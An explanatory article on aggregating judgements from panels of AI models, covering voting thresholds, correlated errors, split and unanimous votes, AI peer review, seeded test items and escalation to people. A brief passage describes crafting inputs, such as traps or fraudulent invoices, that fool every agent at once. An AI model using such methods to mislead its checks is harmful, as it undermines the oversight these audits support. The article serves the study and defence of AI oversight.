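A typical draft is often the safer choice. If sales fell according to nine summaries of a company report but rose according to a tenth, the tenth is probably wrong. Choosing the draft most similar to the others works well here, as voting does in mathematics, because mistakes tend to differ from one another. Chen and colleagues also consider low variety appropriate for physics and policy, where facts or established positions limit the range of good answers.

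Some texts should be conventional. Readers of a fire notice, a contract clause or the instructions for a medicine want the expected information in the expected place, and an original phrase could mislead them.

Readers may like some predictability even in fiction. In Tutone and colleagues' data, people rated stories with more predictable wording slightly higher for effectiveness and elaboration. The correlations were weak (about 0.2), but they suggest that typicality bias may partly be a reasonable preference for text that is easy to read.

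Unusual answers are also often worse. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026), a blog post about a tool that asks twelve models for recommendations, describes a question about the best bedroom colour. Eleven models suggested green, cream or greige, and one suggested terracotta. The author liked the terracotta, but found that outliers in general were more likely to be interesting than better. The sample was small and informal, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't pick a draft just because it's different.

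### Keeping good work that is unusual

Several remedies are meant to preserve variety before anyone chooses a draft. One is blind peer feedback, which Li and colleagues tested with three agents. Each agent writes a story, comments on the others' first drafts and revises its own using their comments. It never sees the others' revisions, so it has less opportunity to copy them. GPT-4o gave the resulting stories an average of 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for discussion, 3.74 for debate and 3.54 for a single agent. The stories' distance from classic science fiction was 0.441, hardly more than the 0.435 for discussion. Using more than three agents lowered the scores.

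Blind feedback takes about nine times as much computation as a single draft, and the study did not compare it with writing nine separate drafts and choosing the best. Nine students also rated the blind-feedback stories, and their ratings matched GPT-4o's fairly well. They did not read the other stories, so their ratings don't show whether people would prefer the blind-feedback ones.

Having agents write before they talk has a less certain effect on variety. In their main results, Chen and colleagues credit a blind first round with more varied ideas early in the discussion. But in their controlled test, the blind round lowered the variety of the final proposals from 3.13 to 2.67 for agents playing senior researchers, and made almost no difference for those playing students. Even so, the independent drafts let the operator go back to an idea that the discussion dropped.

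The evidence for mixing models is stronger. Over 20 topics, student groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had a Vendi score of 3.40, against 2.75 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. In a smaller test on five topics, mixing models did not raise the score of student groups but raised that of expert groups from 2.20 to 2.94. Bhat and colleagues found that a Mistral model tended to repeat itself, but its ideas were consistently unlike those of other models. Such a model can be useful on a panel even if it would be a poor choice alone.

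The wording of the request also affects how varied the answers are. Bhat and colleagues found that models gave more varied answers when asked for "wild ideas" instead of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so some of the extra variety may have been in the phrasing rather than the ideas.

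An operator can also ask one model for many answers in a single reply, so that the model can avoid repeating itself. Verbalized Sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, also asks for the probability of each answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, the operator might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then draw one at random using those weights. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 77.6%.

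More variety among the drafts helps little if the final choice removes it, so the operator can keep several outputs. Suppose 60% of readers give campaign X a score of 9 and campaign Y a 3, the other 40% do the reverse, and everyone gives campaign Z a 7. If only one campaign can run, Z has the best average score, at 7, compared with 6.6 for X and 5.4 for Y. But if X and Y can both run and each reader sees the one they prefer, the average is 9. Such divided tastes are common. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to compare each pair of responses, the raters often disagreed about which was better. AI judges' scores also matched human ratings less well on responses that divided people, so an AI judge is poorly suited to choosing which campaigns to keep.

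If only one draft can win, the operator can select the one with the strongest support instead of the one with the fewest objections. In the example with five judges, this means counting scores of 9 or more, which favours draft B. The studies described here did not test this rule on panels, but a similar idea is used in training. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a method called DivPO selects training examples to preserve rare but high-quality responses.

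Counting only top scores is also risky, because a judge may give one by accident. If each judge gives an undeserved top score 10% of the time, a single judge who scores twenty mediocre drafts will overrate two of them on average. If the rule requires top scores from at least three of five independent judges, the chance of overrating any one mediocre draft falls to 0.9%. Judges that share a taste will make the same mistakes, so the judges should be different models or, better, people who know the audience.

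The operator should also read the objections before ignoring them. The two judges who gave draft B a 3 and a 2 may have noticed a false claim or a breach of the brief. If so, the writer can correct the fault and keep the idea. If they just disliked the joke, the fact that three other judges loved it is a good reason to use it.

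## Deciding how much agreement is enough

Requiring top scores from three of five judges is a *k-of-n rule*, under which a panel of n agents approves a proposal if at least k vote for it. If k equals n, a single objection blocks the proposal, and if k is 1, a single supporter is enough to approve it. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this choice in 1986 by comparing hierarchies, in which a project has to pass every level, with polyarchies, in which any one unit can adopt it. Li and Hai note that unanimity keeps out more bad proposals but also rejects more good ones, while a permissive rule lets in more of both.

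### How the costs of mistakes set the threshold

The best value of k depends on how common bad proposals are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Li and Hai combine these into one number:

κ = (share of proposals that are bad × cost of approving a bad one) / (share that are good × cost of rejecting a good one)

The best rule is the one with the smallest loss:

loss = share of good proposals rejected + κ × share of bad proposals approved

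The table applies this to five independent agents that each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones.

| Approvals required | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Best rule when κ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 76.3% | 0.001 to 0.016 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.016 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.19 to 2.3 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 2.3 to 28 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 28 to 336 |

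The ranges come from comparing neighbouring rules. Requiring four approvals instead of three changes the outcome only for proposals with exactly three, which include 20.5% of the good ones and 8.8% of the bad ones. The stricter rule is therefore better if κ is above 20.5 / 8.8, or about 2.3.

Suppose that approving a bad proposal does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If half of all proposals are bad, κ is 10 and the panel should require four approvals. If only one in twenty is bad, κ is about 0.5 and a simple majority is best. Each threshold is best over a wide range of κ, so a rough estimate of the harms is often enough.

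Shared errors weaken the protection of a strict rule. If the agents' errors have a latent correlation of 0.6, about what Li and Hai measured between models from different families, all five agents approve about 5% of bad proposals, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. They also unanimously approve more of the good ones, about 55%. If half of all proposals are good, a unanimously approved one is about 91% likely to be good, compared with 99.7% with independent errors. If the agents always voted alike, every threshold would give the same result as asking one of them.

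### A test of thresholds with 28 models

Li and Hai tested whether an operator can use past votes to choose a better threshold than a majority. Twenty of their models had downloadable weights, and they used the other eight through online services. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks:

- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that might or might not support it
- 400 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error
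- 357 short programs, 157 of which the researchers had altered so that they failed a test
- 400 answers to questions, each either true or a plausible misconception

Each model judged every item four times, which produced 174,384 votes. The researchers formed committees of three to nine agents, some drawn from a single model and some from several, and set κ at five values from 0.25 to 4. They used the odd-numbered items to estimate the agents' error rates and correlations and to choose a threshold for each committee, then measured the loss on the even-numbered items.

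| Way of choosing the threshold | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| From the costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From the costs and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

The full method cut the loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting. About 82% of that reduction came from accounting for the costs and each agent's error rates, and the other 18% from modelling shared errors. Modelling shared errors changed the threshold in 41% of cases but lowered the loss by only 1.73 points, perhaps because neighbouring thresholds often have similar losses. It also made the predicted losses more accurate, which would help an operator decide whether to use the committee at all.

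These committees still made many mistakes. Their loss was about 51, roughly half the 100 they would have scored by rejecting every item regardless of the votes. The main comparison is with majority voting, so it doesn't show whether the committees did better than their best members. The even-numbered items also came from the same four tests as the odd-numbered ones, and a threshold may work less well on new kinds of items.

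### What a split vote means

People may trust a panel less when they see it divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often an ideal panel would look divided. Its n agents are independent, have the same competence p and answer a yes-or-no question. The researchers count a panel as visibly divided if each side has at least two votes, because a lone dissenter may simply have made a mistake. With q for 1 − p, the probability is:

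P(visible split) = 1 − pⁿ⁻¹ · (p + nq) − qⁿ⁻¹ · (q + np)

The formula subtracts the chance that at most one agent is wrong and the chance that at most one is right.

If twenty independent agents are each right 90% of the time, their majority is correct more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two of them dissent about 61% of the time. As a panel grows, both a correct majority and a visible split become almost certain. In a large panel where each agent is right with probability p, adding an agent multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of near-unanimity by about p. These factors are equal when p = 0.8.

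If competence is 0.8 or higher, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 0.8, the split becomes more likely once there are enough agents: 6 for a competence of 0.6, 14 for 0.7 and 32 for 0.75. The majority is still becoming more reliable at these sizes, so an operator has no reason to stop adding independent agents there, even though the user will see more disagreement.

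The margin of a vote does affect how far to trust the result. With 14 agents and a competence of 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Six votes on each side cancel out and leave a margin of two:

odds that the majority is right = (p / q)^margin = (0.7 / 0.3)² = 5.4

A narrow split can provide the same evidence as a panel of only two agents that agree. Sasahara and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to lower one's trust after such a split.

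The formula assumes that the operator knows the agents' competence on the question. A hundred independent agents with a competence of 0.7 would almost never split 51–49, since about seventy of them should be right. Such a vote suggests that the question is harder than usual and the agents are close to guessing, so the majority is probably less reliable than the formula implies.

A panel can also disagree too rarely. Sasahara and colleagues call it a *dissent deficit* when a panel splits less often on test questions than independent agents of the same competence would. Easy questions and differences in competence can also cause a deficit, but any deficit that remains after allowing for them is evidence of shared errors.

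### When unanimity is a warning

Under the same ideal assumptions, unanimous agents are right with odds of (p / q)ⁿ. When five agents with a competence of 0.8 all agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. But a fault that affects every agent also produces unanimity. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues studied this problem in 2016, using examples such as witnesses who all pick the same suspect from an identity parade. A large group of honest witnesses should include a few who make mistakes. If they all pick the same suspect, a flaw in the parade becomes a more likely explanation, an effect known as the *paradox of unanimity*.

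Suppose an AI panel answers yes-or-no questions, a small share of which are traps containing a misleading phrase that makes every agent answer wrongly. On the other questions, the agents are independent and each is right 80% of the time. The table gives the chance that a unanimous answer is right.

| Number of agents, all in agreement | No traps | 1% traps | 5% traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 76% |
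| 3 | 98.5% | 96.6% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 96.9% | 86.1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 91.4% | 67.1% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 53.3% | 18.0% |

When 5% of questions are traps, unanimous agreement among three agents is better evidence that an answer is correct than unanimous agreement among ten. Twenty agents all answer an ordinary question correctly only about 1.2% of the time, so most of their unanimous answers are to trap questions.

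Real tests also contain easy questions, which make unanimous answers more likely to be right. If 60% of the questions are so easy that every agent gets them right, 35% are ordinary and 5% are traps, the accuracy of unanimous answers levels off at 60 / 65, or about 92%, as agents are added. Kohli's nine judges were close to this on MNLI, where 90.9% of their unanimous answers were right.

Li and Hai point out that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a vote with some dissent if errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. As an extreme example, suppose five agents judge good proposals independently and each approves 80% of them. On bad proposals they always vote together, approving 25%. A four-to-one approval then proves the proposal is good, because the agents never split over a bad one. Good proposals get all five votes 33% of the time and bad ones 25%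 of the time, so if half of all proposals are good, a unanimously approved one is only 57% likely to be good.

This could happen when someone designs bad proposals to fool the panel. A fraudulent invoice might contain exactly the details every agent checks for, while an honest one has an irregularity that worries one of them.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Operators often use agreement as a measure of confidence when they have no correct answers to check against. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this practice using work by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. They ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME (competition mathematics), producing 265,000 answers. Ding compared the share of runs that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right.

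Accuracy rose with agreement, but only weakly. Across twelve combinations of model, request and test, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was higher on the mathematics questions, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on the four-option science questions. The table shows how often at least 80% of the runs agreed on a science question, and how often the agreed answer was wrong.

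| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

The rows use partly different questions, but the GPT-4.1 row and the first GPT-4.1-mini row use the same ones. GPT-4.1, the larger model, agreed with itself more often, but its majority answers were slightly less accurate overall (48%, against 52% for mini). An operator who accepted every answer with 80% agreement would therefore have accepted more answers from GPT-4.1 and made more mistakes than with mini.

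These models are now old, and most of the requests did not ask for reasoning. A smaller exploratory check on three newer Anthropic models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence in the strongest one. Some confident errors also recurred across the two companies' models more often than chance would predict. Ding concludes that agreement is more useful for deciding where to spend extra computation than for deciding which answers to accept.

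### Eight AI reviewers and three human ones

Scientific peer review is a hard case because there is no answer key for a paper's quality. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with the human review records at four stages: the first reviews, the authors' replies, the reviewers' discussion and the area chair's final decision.

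Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other people's did. But a panel of all eight models was only as good at scoring papers as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Their pooled reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Later stages did not correct the shared errors, and the models tended to agree with one another. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), models that read one another's reviews gave more similar scores, but those scores were no closer to the human ones. In a separate experiment, nine AI systems acted as area chairs, and all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Wei and colleagues also tried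 six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that discouraged conformity and lists of weaknesses the panel had missed. None both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

All these results use human judgement as the standard, which is itself unreliable. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found low agreement among people reviewing the same grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The main measure of missed weaknesses also leaves out real faults that only the models noticed. If all eight models valued something that human reviewers tend to overlook, the study would count this as a shared error.

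AI reviews may be better than human ones in some respects. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with human reviews that editors and authors had considered unusually good, and found that the AI reviews did better on every measure it used. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) objects that one of the judges was ChatGPT, which may share the AI reviewer's preferences, and that the editors who also judged the reviews had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. An AI review can be more useful than a human one even if seven more like it add very little.

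### Testing the panel with known and unanswerable questions

An operator can avoid relying on human opinion by seeding the panel's work with items that have known answers. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) added one methodological or statistical flaw to each of 200 published articles from 20 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. On the original articles, the models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, and one model did so every time. That model's recommendations can't distinguish sound articles from faulty ones, so seeded items should include good work as well as bad.

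The operator can then record how often the panel is right at each vote count, such as 9–0, 8–1 and 7–2. These figures already include the effect of shared errors, so the operator doesn't need to assume that the agents are independent. However, they require many items. If 100 unanimous answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 unanimous answers without an error.

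The operator can use the same items to compare the panel with its best member, provided they chose that member and set the panel's threshold using other items.

Figures measured on one version of a model can be useless for the next. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave the same submissions to earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. The share of papers each model would accept fell by 52 percentage points for Opus and 53 for Gemini. A threshold that let through a reasonable number of papers before an update could reject nearly all of them afterwards.

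Some test questions should have no right answer. For example, the operator could invent two suppliers with identical records and ask which is more reliable. The agents should answer that they can't tell. If nine out of ten choose the supplier listed first, a 9–1 vote on a real comparison may also be due to the order. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that some models agreed even about random strings, and part of the agreement in Ding's study came from the position of the options.

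### Checks from outside the panel

People should check a random sample of the panel's unanimous decisions, because a rule that sends only disputed cases to a person never exposes errors the whole panel shares. They should reach their own verdicts before seeing the panel's. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one of the researchers did this for 132 decisions by an AI panel on whether a review had detected a planted error. The person and the panel agreed on 127. In the other five, the panel credited the review with a detection and the person did not. Adding similar agents wouldn't correct a consistent lean like this, so it matters despite the 96% agreement.

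The sample also has to include items the panel did not nominate. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of these. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone chose 30, reviewer 2 alone chose 30, and both chose 6. If reviewers 1 and 2 chose independently, the number of good papers all three missed would be about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. If they tend to miss the same papers, the number is higher. The panel would have found at most 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%, even though the experts accepted most of its nominations. Experts who read a random 192 of the 800 papers nobody nominated should find at least 36 good ones.

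### When to hand the decision to a person

The costs that set the voting threshold can also set a written rule for when to escalate a case to a person. Suppose a wrong approval costs $900, a wrong rejection costs $100, and a person can settle the case correctly for $20. If P is the chance that the proposal is good, approving it has an expected cost of $900 × (1 − P), and rejecting it has an expected cost of $100 × P. To keep the expected cost below $20, the panel should approve only if P is above 97.8%, reject only if P is below 20%, and send every other case to a person.

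If the five agents described earlier made independent errors, a unanimous approval would pass this test, because P would be 99.7%. With a latent correlation of 0.6, P is about 91% and the expected cost of approving is about $80, so even a unanimous approval should go to a person.

For questions with several possible answers, *From Debate to Decision* (Wang and colleagues) averages the probabilities that three models give each answer after a debate, then uses a method called *conformal prediction* to choose which answers to keep. The operator uses questions with known answers to find how low the correct answer's average probability tends to go. With 99 such questions and a target of keeping the correct answer 95% of the time, the program takes the 95th highest of the correct answers' average probabilities. If that is 20%, the program keeps every answer to a new question whose average probability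 is at least 20%.

If only one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question. As long as the new questions resemble the old ones, the correct answer will be among those kept at least 95% of the time on average. The system may be right less often than that when it acts alone. For example, if it acts on 60% of questions and is right on 92% of those, it still meets the 95% target if the correct answer is always among those kept for the other 40%.

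In their experiments, 586 debates ended with all the models agreeing on a wrong answer. The method would have sent 81.9% of these to a person and let the other 106 or so through. It can catch such cases because models that choose the same answer may still give another one a substantial probability. Simple cut-offs on the average probability caught about as many errors, so an operator who doesn't need the formal guarantee or a list of possible answers can use one of those.

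The rule should also depend on the votes cast before any discussion. Of the questions on which the models first disagreed, 23.9% ended in a unanimous wrong answer. An operator who has kept the first votes can send questions with early disagreement to a person, even when the final vote is unanimous.
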